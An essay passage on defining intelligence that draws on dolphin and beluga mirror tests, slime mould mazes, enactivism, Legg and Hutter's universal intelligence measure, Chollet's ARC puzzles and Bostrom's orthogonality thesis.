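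In *Through the looking glass*, Loth, Güntürkün and colleagues (2022) designed a better test. They put yellow dye around one of a dolphin's eyes and transparent dye around the other. If the dolphin merely liked mirrors or felt something on its skin, it would have no reason to favour the yellow side. Three of the four dolphins spent more time at the mirror when they had a yellow mark. The dolphins usually showed the mirror their right eye because of the direction they swam, but they favoured the left eye when it was yellow.

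The fourth dolphin, Darwin, did not use the mirror to inspect his marks, so he seemed to have failed. But the researchers then looked at what he did near the surface of the water, which also reflects, and found that he turned his marked eye upwards more than the other one. This was a single animal in a pool, but anyone who had watched only the mirror would have mistaken his choice of a different reflector for a lack of ability.

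A study of beluga whales, relatives of dolphins, shows how much such tests depend on an animal's interest. Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales*, analysed 2001 recordings of four belugas. Two, one of which may have had cataracts, rarely went near the mirror, so the researchers didn't give them the mark test. Of the other two, one passed a single mark test in a series. The two untested whales may not have recognised themselves, seen well or cared, and we can't tell which from the recordings.

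### Are dolphins special?

*Are Dolphins Not as Smart as We Thought?* (Vance, 2013) reported that some scientists questioned dolphins' reputation for intelligence. That year, Manger published a long critique of the behavioural studies, and newspapers claimed that Justin Gregg, a researcher with the Dolphin Communication Project, had called dolphins less intelligent than chickens. Gregg told Southern Fried Science that he hadn't said this. He thinks that dolphins do about as well as great apes and crows on many tests, and that people underestimate chickens.

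Güntürkün accepts much of Manger's criticism but not his overall verdict. He finds that other species have matched each of dolphins' achievements. Bonobos and a parrot named Alex learned to use symbols, magpies pass mirror tests, and some dogs know the names of over 200 toys. But he calls dolphins cognitive generalists because they learn quickly and transfer what they have learned to new situations in every major area researchers have tested.

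Marino replies to the sceptics that dolphins are no less intelligent if other animals share their abilities, just as humans are no less intelligent when a chimpanzee solves a puzzle. The sceptics have a good case against ranking dolphins second, but a much weaker case that dolphins aren't intelligent.

### Tools without hands

Some bottlenose dolphins in Shark Bay, Australia, pull sponges off the seafloor and wear them on their snouts for protection while they poke around in the sand for hidden fish. Mothers pass the habit on, mostly to their daughters. *Training the Concept of Innovate in Dolphins* (Yeater, Dudzinski and colleagues, 2024) mentions that some dolphins in the same population also trap fish in large empty shells.

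Dolphins do use tools when a tool helps them get food, even though they have to carry it in their mouths. This counts against the idea that they have no interest in technology. But Güntürkün considers sponge-carrying modest compared with tool use by primates, parrots and crows, some of which can change how they make or use a tool when the problem changes.

It is hard to say how much of this difference comes from ability. A crow can hold a twig in its beak and brace it with a foot, but a dolphin can't brace anything, and wood and sharp stones are scarce in open water. Dolphins also can't smelt metal, because they have no fire. A human engineer in a dolphin's body would know how a furnace works but couldn't build one. So dolphins' lack of technology would be unsurprising even if they were much more intelligent than the tests suggest, though it can't show that they are.

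### Rewarding only what is new

The experiment most relevant to motivation began by accident at Sea Life Park in Hawaii in the 1960s. *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior* (Pryor and Chase, 2014) describes how trainers wanted to show audiences the first step in teaching a new behaviour. At each show, they chose something that Malia, a rough-toothed dolphin, had not been rewarded for before. When she did it, they blew a whistle and gave her a fish. After a while, Malia began to do new things on her own. She coasted across the tank upside down with her tail in the air, swam in corkscrews and drew lines in the silt with her fin.

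Karen Pryor, Richard Haag and Joseph O'Reilly then tried to repeat this with a less experienced dolphin, Hou, and published the results in 1969. The procedure was roughly as follows:

1. Three people watched Hou, two from above the water and one through the glass wall of the tank.
2. When Hou did something that was not part of normal swimming and had not earned a reward in an earlier session, the trainer whistled and gave her a fish.
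3. Behaviours from earlier sessions were supposed to earn nothing. In practice, the trainers sometimes had to reward old behaviours to keep her going.

At first Hou did not look inventive. In one early session she leapt out of the water in front of the trainer and swam in a large circle, repeating this 25 times in twelve and a half minutes without earning a fish. On the 16th day of training, she suddenly began to twist and somersault in the air. She performed one new flip 44 times and added three other behaviours that the trainers had not seen from her.

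The anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who worked next door, thought Malia had learned something about the situation as a whole, namely that her trainers wanted novelty. He called this deutero-learning, or learning at a higher level, according to Guddemi (2023). A simpler explanation is that animals tend to vary their behaviour when they stop getting rewards, so the trainers may just have rewarded the variations as they appeared. *The Creative Porpoise Revisited* (Holth, 2012) disputes the common reading that the 1969 report showed that trainers can reward novelty itself.

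Herman's later work makes the simpler explanation less convincing, at least for bottlenose dolphins. His animals learned to respond to a "create" gesture with a behaviour of their own choosing. If the trainer repeated the gesture, they had to do something different, and they usually did. Pairs could even create a behaviour together in close synchrony, although the researchers could not find out how they agreed on it. A dolphin has to remember what it just did to follow the rule, but it doesn't need a general idea of novelty.

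Hou would have seemed dull to an observer in her first two weeks and creative a month later. She probably learned a good deal during her 16 days, unlike the Ohio chimpanzees, who already knew the rule when they first saw the numerals, so the reward did not simply uncover an existing ability. Still, trainers who reward the same jump every day will keep seeing that jump, however inventive the dolphin could be. The intelligence that observers can see in an animal depends partly on which behaviour benefits it.

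It is less clear whether dolphins enjoy inventing things for its own sake. When Yeater and colleagues asked 12 bottlenose dolphins in Honduras to innovate, the dolphins kept trying despite errors. The researchers suggest that the task was rewarding in itself, but correct answers also earned rewards, so the dolphins may have kept going for those.

Malia and Hou's behavior outside training is better evidence. Hou learned to leap over the partitions between tanks to reach other dolphins. Once, when a trainer was busy at another tank, Malia jumped out of the water unprompted, slid across six feet of wet pavement and tapped the trainer on the ankle. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that dolphins solve problems on their own initiative when they want company or attention.

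Dolphins also have some human-like drives. Male bottlenose dolphins in Shark Bay form alliances to compete for females, and these alliances sometimes team up against others. Dolphins, like chimpanzees, are therefore poor evidence that intelligence can exist without any such drives.

Even if dolphins don't want cities, that would explain very little. An animal can hardly want something it has no idea of, and for most of human history nobody wanted a city either. People probably began to want cities only after they had the ability and the means to live in large settlements, so dolphins might lack the desire because they lack the ability and the means.

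### Intelligence as resemblance to humans

In his book *Are Dolphins Really Smart?*, Gregg defines intelligence as a measure of how closely a thing's behaviour resembles an adult human's. He told Southern Fried Science that most people, though not necessarily scientists, use the idea this way. Dolphins score well on this measure for animals that look nothing like us, because they live in complex societies and can use symbols.

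The definition plausibly describes how people usually judge intelligence, and it explains why they are so impressed by a dolphin that follows a grammatical instruction. But it has odd consequences as an account of what intelligence is. No being could ever be more intelligent than humans, since nothing can resemble humans more than humans do. And because adult humans typically want money and status, a dolphin would become more intelligent if it began hoarding coins, and a mathematician would become slightly less intelligent by turning down a million dollars. One could avoid this by counting only resemblance in reasoning and learning, but then one would already need to know which human behaviour is intelligent, which the definition was supposed to settle.

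Chris Parsons, another dolphin researcher, suggested calling Gregg's concept "human-like intelligence". He said that judging other species by this standard is like judging how well a fish moves by its ability to ride a bicycle.

Gregg doesn't think resembling humans is necessarily good. In *What's so great about human intelligence?* (2022), he argues that our understanding of causes has given us weapons of mass destruction and climate change, and that most animals get by without that understanding. The dolphins in Adams's joke take a similar view. But his argument is about whether intelligence is good for a species, and a highly intelligent species could still destroy itself.

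In *Profiling nonhuman intelligence* (2014), Herzing tried to avoid using humans as the standard altogether. She proposed replacing a single ranking with a profile of each kind of being on five dimensions: encephalization or its equivalent, the complexity of communication signals, the complexity of individuals, the complexity of social life, and interaction with other species. She applied the profile to dolphins, octopuses, bees, microbes and machines, which differ so much that a single ranking would mean very little.

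A profile can show that an octopus is a capable individual with hardly any social life, whereas an average would hide this. But Herzing's choice of dimensions still reflects what humans find important. Humans are good at social life and communication, and a solitary animal scores low on both however well it solves problems. The first dimension also has the same problems as EQ. Marino, who also prefers profiles to rankings, doubts that people can completely escape the bias towards human abilities, because they may be unable to recognise an ability that humans lack entirely.

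## Slime moulds and the claim that only living things can be intelligent

Herzing's comparison of very different beings included microbes. The single-celled organism that researchers most often discuss in connection with intelligence is *Physarum polycephalum*, a yellow slime mould. It has no neurons and nobody thinks it has ambitions, but it has to find food and avoids bright light.

In its feeding stage, *Physarum* is one cell with millions of nuclei. Reid (2023), in *Thoughts from the forest floor*, reports that it can cover 900 square centimetres, about the area of a large pizza, and creep at up to 5 centimetres an hour. If someone cuts it up, each piece becomes an independent slime mould within minutes. A fan-shaped front searches for bacteria and yeast, and a network of tubes behind it carries fluid back and forth.

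Every patch of the *Physarum* cell contracts rhythmically. A patch near food pulses faster and softens, so fluid flows towards it and the cell moves that way. Light and some salts make a patch stiffen, which keeps fluid out. Given several foods, the cell spreads itself over them in proportions that bring it close to its ideal balance of protein and carbohydrate. It therefore has goals in the thin sense.

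### A maze, a railway and a trap

In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues filled a small maze with the slime mould *Physarum* and put food at two points. Over about eight hours it withdrew from the dead ends and the longer routes, until a single tube ran between the food sources. It always kept the shorter path at a fork where one path was about a fifth shorter than the other, but where the paths differed by only about 2%, it sometimes kept one and sometimes the other.

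Some other maze results are less impressive. Reid points out that when the walls cut into the jelly on the maze floor, chemicals from the food can only spread along the corridors, and the slime mould just follows the trail. No one has given the same slime mould the same maze twice, so these experiments don't test learning.

Atsushi Tero, Nakagaki and colleagues tried a harder problem in 2010. They put food on a map of the Tokyo region at points representing railway stations. Within about 26 hours, *Physarum* had connected them in a network whose total length and directness were close to those of the real railway. The railway was less vulnerable to a broken link, which would cut off part of it in about 4% of cases, compared with 14% to 20% for the slime mould's networks.

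In the third experiment, *Physarum* had to leave the most direct route to its food. Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) placed a U-shaped barrier between the slime mould and a source of sugar (*Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments*). The sugar drew it into the U, where an organism that only followed the sugar would stay stuck. But *Physarum* leaves a trail of slime and tends to avoid places where it finds one. On clean jelly, 96% of the slime moulds reached the food within 120 hours. When the researchers first coated the whole surface with slime, so that a fresh trail no longer stood out, only 33% did.

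The trail works as a memory outside the body. Bees do something similar when they mark flowers they have emptied, as The Conversation notes.

### How the tubes find a short route

Tero, Nakagaki and a colleague had already described the maze result with a simple model. For each tube,

Q = D × (p₁ − p₂) / L

Here Q is the flow through the tube, L is its length, and p₁ − p₂ is the difference in pressure between its ends. D is how easily the tube carries fluid, which rises steeply with its width. In the simplest version, with units that make the constants equal to 1, D then changes at the rate

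dD/dt = |Q| − D

A tube widens if its flow is large for its width, and shrinks if its flow is small.

Suppose two tubes connect the same two food sources, and one tube is twice as long as the other. One unit of fluid flows through the pair, and both tubes start with D = 0.5.

1. The pressure difference is the same for both, so the short tube carries twice as much fluid: 2/3 of a unit, against 1/3.
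2. The short tube's D grows at a rate of 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. The long tube's D shrinks at the same rate.
3. The short tube now carries an even larger share, so it goes on growing at the other's expense.
4. In the end the short tube carries all the fluid, with D = 1, and the long one disappears.

Each stretch of tube responds only to its own flow, so no part of the cell compares the two routes. For the Tokyo network, Tero and colleagues adjusted the growth rule and let different pairs of food sources drive the flow in turn, which allows some spare links to survive.

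### Intelligence or efficient growth?

Nakagaki and colleagues wrote that cellular materials "can show a primitive intelligence". *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* says only that *Physarum* behaves as if it had intelligence.

*On Having No Head* describes the slime mould *Physarum* as carrying out a kind of minimisation principle, the sort of rule by which a soap film settles into the shape with the smallest area. This gives some support to the sceptical view that the slime mould reasons no more than rainwater does when it runs downhill. But nerve cells obey physical laws too, so a simple mechanism can't by itself rule out intelligence. Calling the slime mould's behaviour "growth" doesn't rule it out either, because slime moulds forage partly by growing, as *The role of active movement in fungal ecology and community assembly* explains.

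A more useful question is how far the behaviour adapts to circumstances. *Physarum* adapts in ways that rainwater does not. It usually avoids its own trail, but Reid reports that it will cross one if the signs of food are strong enough. It also avoids trails left by starved slime moulds of the same strain and moves towards those left by well-fed ones.

Slime moulds also show some evidence of learning. In 2016 Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour made slime moulds cross a bridge containing bitter quinine or caffeine to reach food. They were slow at first, but after several days they crossed almost as readily as slime moulds on a plain bridge. Those that had got used to one substance still hesitated at the other, so they weren't simply tired or numb.

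Still, this is one of the simplest forms of learning, and a very crude rule can get an organism out of a U-shaped trap. According to National Geographic's *Brainless creature solves problems with memories of slime*, robots also get round obstacles much better once engineers add an instruction to avoid places they have already been. *Physarum* solves several kinds of problem and learns a little, but nobody has shown that it reasons, so it is at best a borderline case of intelligence.

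If the slime mould *Physarum* is slightly intelligent, intelligence doesn't require a wish for status, company or power. If it isn't intelligent at all, then being alive and having needs is not enough for intelligence. Neither case shows whether something that isn't alive could be intelligent.

### The argument from life and need

Several thinkers have argued that only living things can be intelligent. The philosopher Hans Jonas observed that an organism, unlike a stone, must keep taking in matter and turning it into itself to go on existing. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this autopoiesis, or self-production. A living cell is a network of processes that keeps making its own parts, including the membrane that holds it together.

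Varela and the philosopher Evan Thompson built a theory of mind called enactivism on this idea. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes enacting as bringing forth a meaningful world through embodied engagement with the environment. One of Varela and Thompson's standard examples is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Sugar has a chemical structure whether or not bacteria exist, but it is *food* only because some organism needs it.

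Damasio, who studied EVR, later reached a similar position through homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps things like temperature and blood sugar within the limits it can survive. He thinks minds and feelings arose as ways of managing this process. He credits even bacteria with a hidden kind of intelligence, though not with feelings.

These thinkers differ on details, but the argument runs roughly like this:

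1. A living being must keep itself going, and it can fail.
2. Some things therefore help it and others harm it, whatever any observer thinks.
3. Things can matter only to a being that has something of its own at stake in this way.
4. Intelligence is making sense of what matters and acting accordingly.
5. So only a being that must keep itself going can be intelligent.

In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, Bruiger (2021) concludes that if an artificial system is not in effect an organism, its intelligence belongs to the people who made it. Muñoz, Bernacer, Noë and Thompson made a similar argument in a 2025 letter to *Nature*, *Why AI will never be able to acquire human-level intelligence*. According to Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines*, they argue that human intelligence has a biological foundation, and that language models cannot reproduce it because they have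 no bodies.

One strength of the argument is that it explains where problems come from before anyone puts them in a test. According to Nautilus, Thompson thinks living intelligence is not mainly about solving problems. Unlike a pocket calculator, which never has a problem of its own, an animal that is short of water has one even if no examiner has set it.

### What the argument lets in

The needs that come with being alive are different from human-like drives. The librarian who turned down promotion has to eat, and so did the professor who lost his drive, even if he had no appetite. Dolphins, lemurs and slime moulds have such needs too, so they also qualify for consideration as intelligent. Anyone who accepts that intelligence depends on these needs must therefore reject the argument from wealth and position, because the needs have nothing to do with money or rank.

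Bruiger's biological definition of intelligence is much broader. He defines it as the ability to survive, and accepts that every living thing is therefore intelligent. On that definition a lettuce is intelligent, and it's hard to see why a chimpanzee would be more intelligent. The definition also gives odd results for people, since a doctor who works out how to treat a deadly infection and dies while treating patients has not shown poor intelligence. Thompson's version can avoid this by allowing some living beings to make sense of more things than others, but then sense-making, rather than survival, accounts for differences in intelligence.

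The weakest step is premise 3, because "matter" can mean two things. If it means that the being *feels* that something is good or bad, the argument is about sentience, and *Physarum* and Damasio's bacteria probably don't qualify. Or it may mean only that some outcomes count as success and others as failure, and that the being's behaviour responds to the difference. Bruiger takes this second view, saying that valuing something need not involve conscious feeling. But a chess program also meets this condition, because its behaviour responds to the difference between winning and losing.

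Enactivists would answer that a chess program's standard comes from its programmers, whereas an organism's comes from its own activity. That difference is real, but it concerns whose goal it is. LD, the kitchen aide, reasoned for himself towards a goal he took from an examiner. A defender of the enactivist view can point out that LD was alive and had had needs all his life. The same is true of every human and animal example, so these examples can't show what would happen in a being with no needs.

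Goddu, Noë and Thompson offer a further reason to doubt machines in *LLMs don't know anything*. If coloured lights on a wall keep turning green, yellow, then red, an observer can learn to predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside is producing them, or what would make them stop. Goddu and colleagues argue that humans learn about causes by acting to make the differences they need and want to make.

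If they are right, a being that only ever predicts will lack something important. But the example supports the need to act, not to stay alive. A laboratory robot that switched the traffic light off and recorded what happened to the wall would collect the right kind of evidence, and it could do so for a purpose people had assigned it.

### Inherent values and acquired preferences

The gap in the argument is easier to see in a recent paper from the same tradition, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026), which defines values as systematic preferences with two sources. *Inherent values* come from a living system's drive to keep itself going. Natural selection has built them into the body as shortcuts, so an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. *Acquired preferences* come from outside, as when a language model picks them up from human writing and from people's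 ratings of its answers. If the power fails, the model stops, and Heylighen says it would do nothing to get the power back.

Heylighen thinks that intelligence needs values of some kind, because without them a being could not tell what is relevant. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn. Over 60 turns that makes 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Nobody can check them all, so a player needs some sense of which are worth considering. The problem is much harder in everyday life, where anything might happen next.

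Yet Heylighen also writes that language models have "remarkable intelligence", although in his view they have no inherent values and feel nothing. Their acquired preferences determine what is relevant. He traces the wish for wealth and status to evolutionary competition for scarce resources, so he adds that reasoning like a human does not imply wanting power like a human. If Heylighen is right, intelligence requires standards, but these don't have to come from the needs of a living thing.

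Seth makes a similar distinction in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He argues that consciousness depends on being alive, but treats whether a machine is intelligent as a separate question. Noema's *AI Is Evolving* goes further and states that intelligence does not necessarily require biologically based computation.

### Is survival special?

The main reply to the argument from life is that other difficult goals could make demands similar to those of survival. Trying to survive teaches a creature well because the pressure is constant, mistakes are harmful, and the creature must balance food against safety and rest.

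Chess again provides a small test. In 2018 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, using only the rules and the results of its games. It beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. Evidently it had learned which moves were worth examining, and it did so with the goal of winning and without any need to stay alive.

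Enactivists can fairly object that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, while no rule book lists what may turn out to be relevant in a forest or a marriage. Similarly, Heylighen finds the AI of 2026 impressive on mathematical conjectures but worse than people at open-ended research. Such a gap could support the claim that only living things can be intelligent, but it would have to persist as the systems improve, and it could have other causes, such as too little practice in acting on the world.

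A better test would compare two machines that differ only in what they have at stake. One would have to find its own energy and repair itself, or it would stop working permanently. In 2019, Damasio and Kingson Man proposed similar robots, made of soft, easily damaged materials, that must look after themselves. The other machine would have equally varied experience and an equally demanding goal, but engineers would keep it running whatever it did. Researchers would then give both machines unfamiliar problems unrelated to survival, including some that nobody had pointed out to them.

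If the vulnerable machines consistently did better, and extra training never closed the gap, premise 3 would look much stronger. If both kinds did equally well, having the needs of a living thing would be one way to become intelligent, but not a requirement. Nobody has run this comparison on machines capable enough to settle the matter.

Some defenders may reply that no performance, however good, could show that a machine without needs was intelligent. The word "never" in the title of the *Nature* letter suggests this view. This reply treats intelligence like kindness, which requires goodwill. But people have a practical reason to care about goodwill, because it helps them predict how someone will behave when being kind becomes difficult. To give a similar reason for caring about whether something has the needs of a living thing, defenders would have to name something that a being with those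 needs can work out and a being without them can't. Researchers could then test whether that difference exists.

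## Formal definitions of intelligence that allow any goal

Some computer scientists define intelligence without mentioning life, needs or a body. They consider a system intelligent to the extent that it can achieve goals, and almost anything can be the goal. The best-known of these definitions is universal intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions by psychologists and other experts, condensed them into the idea that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned that idea into a formula.

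### How universal intelligence works

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

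The agent's aim is always to collect as much reward as it can. That sounds narrow, but an environment can give rewards for anything, such as winning at chess or growing tomatoes. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where Σ means adding up the results for every environment μ in the set E. The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing keys.
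- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, averaged over all the ways things might turn out.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on some chosen reference computer. Mathematicians call it Kolmogorov complexity.
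- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the final score. Each extra bit in the program halves the weight.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score, which lies between 0 and 1.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. For example, most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, but then gives 58. Both answers fit the first four numbers, but 58 would be wrong on an IQ test.

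Averaging over so many environments also reduces the effect of luck. The homeowner in Guan's thesis, who got rich because local house prices rose, would do badly in most other environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would too, and Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, because the simple program can learn a little in almost any environment.

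Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that a practical test has to approximate it. The agent with the highest possible score, a mathematical ideal called AIXI, can't run on any real computer either.

### A small example

Suppose there were only three environments, whose shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. Agent A is very good at the simplest and poor at the others, while agent B is average at all three. A third agent knows everything A knows but never acts on it. It still gets 0.1 in each environment, because these environments give a small reward even to an agent that does nothing.

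| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | |
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5125 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |
| Idle agent | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0875 |

A's score, for example, is 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.0125 = 0.5125.

This calculation doesn't refer to feelings or to human-like drives such as the desire for status or company. Legg and Hutter say that consciousness and emotions matter for their purposes only if they change how well an agent performs. But the calculation assumes that the agent is trying to get the reward. The idle agent knows as much as A but gets about a sixth of A's score.

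An agent with the wrong goal does even worse. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that getting the lowest possible score is as hard as getting the highest. An agent that tried to avoid reward in every environment would have to understand those environments as well as AIXI does, but it would get the lowest score.

Universal intelligence measures what psychologists call performance, and treating that performance as ability assumes that every agent is trying. Researchers who test animals know how risky that assumption is, and Legg and Hutter cite Macphail's warning that human testers may misjudge what motivates an animal. They also concede that an agent without any objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but they set this possibility aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical use.

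Legg and Hutter's word "unobservable" is too strong for an agent that would take up a goal if someone gave it one, because we can test its ability. The professor who lost his drive showed no sign of intelligence while he sat in silence, but his neurologist could observe it by asking him a question. Legg and Hutter's point applies only to an agent that no prompt or reward could ever get to act, and it's hard to see what evidence anyone could have that such an agent was intelligent.

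### Who chooses the weights?

With equal weights, B would score 0.5 in the example and A would score 0.4. Which one is more intelligent therefore depends on how much the simplest environment counts, and the formula doesn't fully determine this. The length of the shortest program depends on the reference computer, just as the length of a recipe depends on the language and on how many cooking terms the reader knows. Switching computers changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but a ten-bit change alters a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

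Leike and Hutter showed that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, gets very nearly the highest possible score under some choice of weights.

The small example shows how if we add a fourth environment that gives a reward of 1 to an agent that never moves and 0 to any other. We can then choose a reference computer on which the new environment's program is one bit long and the other three programs are each ten bits longer than before. The fourth environment has a weight of 1/2, and the old weights shrink by a factor of 1,024. The idle agent now scores about 0.5001, almost the maximum, while A scores about 0.0005.

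In each of the original three environments, A does at least as well as the idle agent, so no weights could put the idle agent ahead. But the idle agent does better in the fourth, so some weights would put it ahead. Leike and Hutter proved that when the set includes every environment a computer can simulate, no agent does at least as well as another in all of them and better in some, because there is always an environment that rewards the other agent's habits.

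They call such reference computers unnatural, and few people would want to measure intelligence with one designed to reward idleness. But it is hard to say what makes a reference computer natural. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice between simple reference computers to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Eight years later, Hutter and Leike concluded that the score is "entirely subjective" and that nobody had found a natural choice. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

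A more basic objection is that there may be no right weights. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) notes that adding up scores assumes we can compare success in very different environments on one scale. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) deny that we can do this without being arbitrary. They accept that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, but they argue that for any formula that turns this ability into a number, another is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

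Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this a nonlinear model because it doesn't place all minds on a line from less to more intelligent. Humans do well on a small selection of tasks, but they can't detect electric fields in water or hover in place while dodging softballs. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have "strange intelligence", with superhuman insight in some areas and mistakes that few humans would make, so one such mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. Their view makes it hard to rank a dolphin against a chimpanzee, but it still allows some comparisons. A dolphin can be ranked against a thermostat, and a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any plausible standard.

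Legg and Hutter no longer use the formula literally. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report they co-wrote, treats it as a guide to what happens as the range of tasks widens. The report also suggests that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the measure to tasks that interest humans now or in future. That would make the score more useful to us, but it would also reintroduce human preferences through the weights.

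The argument from wealth and position is an extreme case of this. It gives nearly all the weight to one environment, the competition for money and rank, and assumes that everyone in it is trying to win. The librarian who turned down promotion gets a low score there because he or she wasn't trying to win.

### Measuring how fast a system learns

The AI researcher François Chollet has a different complaint about measuring success on tasks. A system can perform well because it started with relevant knowledge or practised a lot, neither of which makes it intelligent. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two learners reach the same level at a new and difficult task, the more intelligent is the one who needed less prior knowledge and experience. AlphaZero played tens of millions of games against itself to master chess, so on this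 measure a child who plays decently after fifty games may well be the better learner.

Chollet regards intelligence as a process and skill as its output. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we mean by the word. Legg and Hutter also give some credit for fast learning, because an agent that learns slowly misses rewards in the meantime. But they don't penalise an agent for using a lot of computing power. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

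Chollet's best-known tests are the ARC puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A later version consists of small games without instructions, so the player also has to find out what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures efficiency by comparing the number of moves a player needs the first time it plays a game with the number humans need.

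According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), Chollet's definition applies whether or not a system sets its own goals. It doesn't require human-like drives either, and curiosity could even lower the score, because a player who keeps pressing a button to see what happens uses up moves. Still, every skill involves a standard of success, and a system that never tries anything acquires no skills. Here too, the system has to adopt a goal for the length of the test.

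*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) tries to leave goals out by measuring the capacity to achieve them. Its measure still relies on a standard, because it depends on whether a system's outputs are correct for their context, but that standard can belong entirely to the person doing the measuring.

### The orthogonality thesis

If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, it might serve any goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls a version of this idea the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a point can be high on one axis and anywhere on the other.

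Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A planner can use these skills to cure malaria or to count the grains of sand on a beach. Counting sand seems an absurd goal for a brilliant mind because the only brilliant minds we know are human, and humans are very similar to one another. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the range of possible minds.

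The thesis is easier to accept if we distinguish intelligence from being reasonable in every way. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except for pain on Tuesdays. We may call this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning around it, for example by scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays.

Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also about what is possible, not what is easy to build.

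Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, says outright that the thesis is false if taken literally, and defends a narrower one. It says that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal, provided the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. His main arguments run as follows:

1. AIXI works with any reward signal. Whatever the goal, a designer can pair it with a reward and get an ideal agent that pursues it.
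2. AIXI can't exist in our world, but we can imagine it designing an agent that could. That agent would pursue the same goal as effectively as physics allows.
3. Someone who says that no intelligent agent could have a certain goal must also say that a rich and highly motivated society would fail to build one, even with a million years to try.

The second step has a gap, because the most effective agent that physics allows might still not be very effective. The third step is more persuasive, since it is hard to see why the society would always fail. But Armstrong also asks whether a motivated society could pursue the goal itself, and suggests a threat as a possible motivation. A society that made paperclips under threat would show that intelligence can *serve* that goal. Its final goal would still be to survive, much as a child solving an examiner's puzzles may really want to go out and play.

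The thesis that intelligence can go with almost any goal counts against the claim that intelligence requires human-like drives. Even if the thesis is right, intelligence might still require some goal.

### Would an intelligent agent question its goals?

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), argue that people who worry about superintelligent machines use two notions of intelligence. These people predict that machines will surpass us in general intelligence, the kind humans have, but they treat intelligence as only skill at choosing means when they say that such a machine could pursue any goal. Humans can also ask whether their goals are worth pursuing. A machine with general intelligence could do so too, and it might give up a goal such as making paperclips. A machine that couldn't question its goals would lack an ability that humans have,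 and Müller and Cannon doubt that it would be intelligent enough to be a threat.

This is a good reason to be careful with the word "intelligence", but it doesn't show that reflection would lead every agent to sensible goals. People who question one of their goals usually judge it by other things they care about. A man who decides he works too much, for example, may be thinking of his children. An agent that cared only about paperclips could think about its goal for a century and find no reason to change it. Müller and Cannon could reply that some goals are wrong whatever one cares about, and that a sufficiently intelligent agent would see this and act accordingly, but philosophers have argued for centuries about whether that is true.

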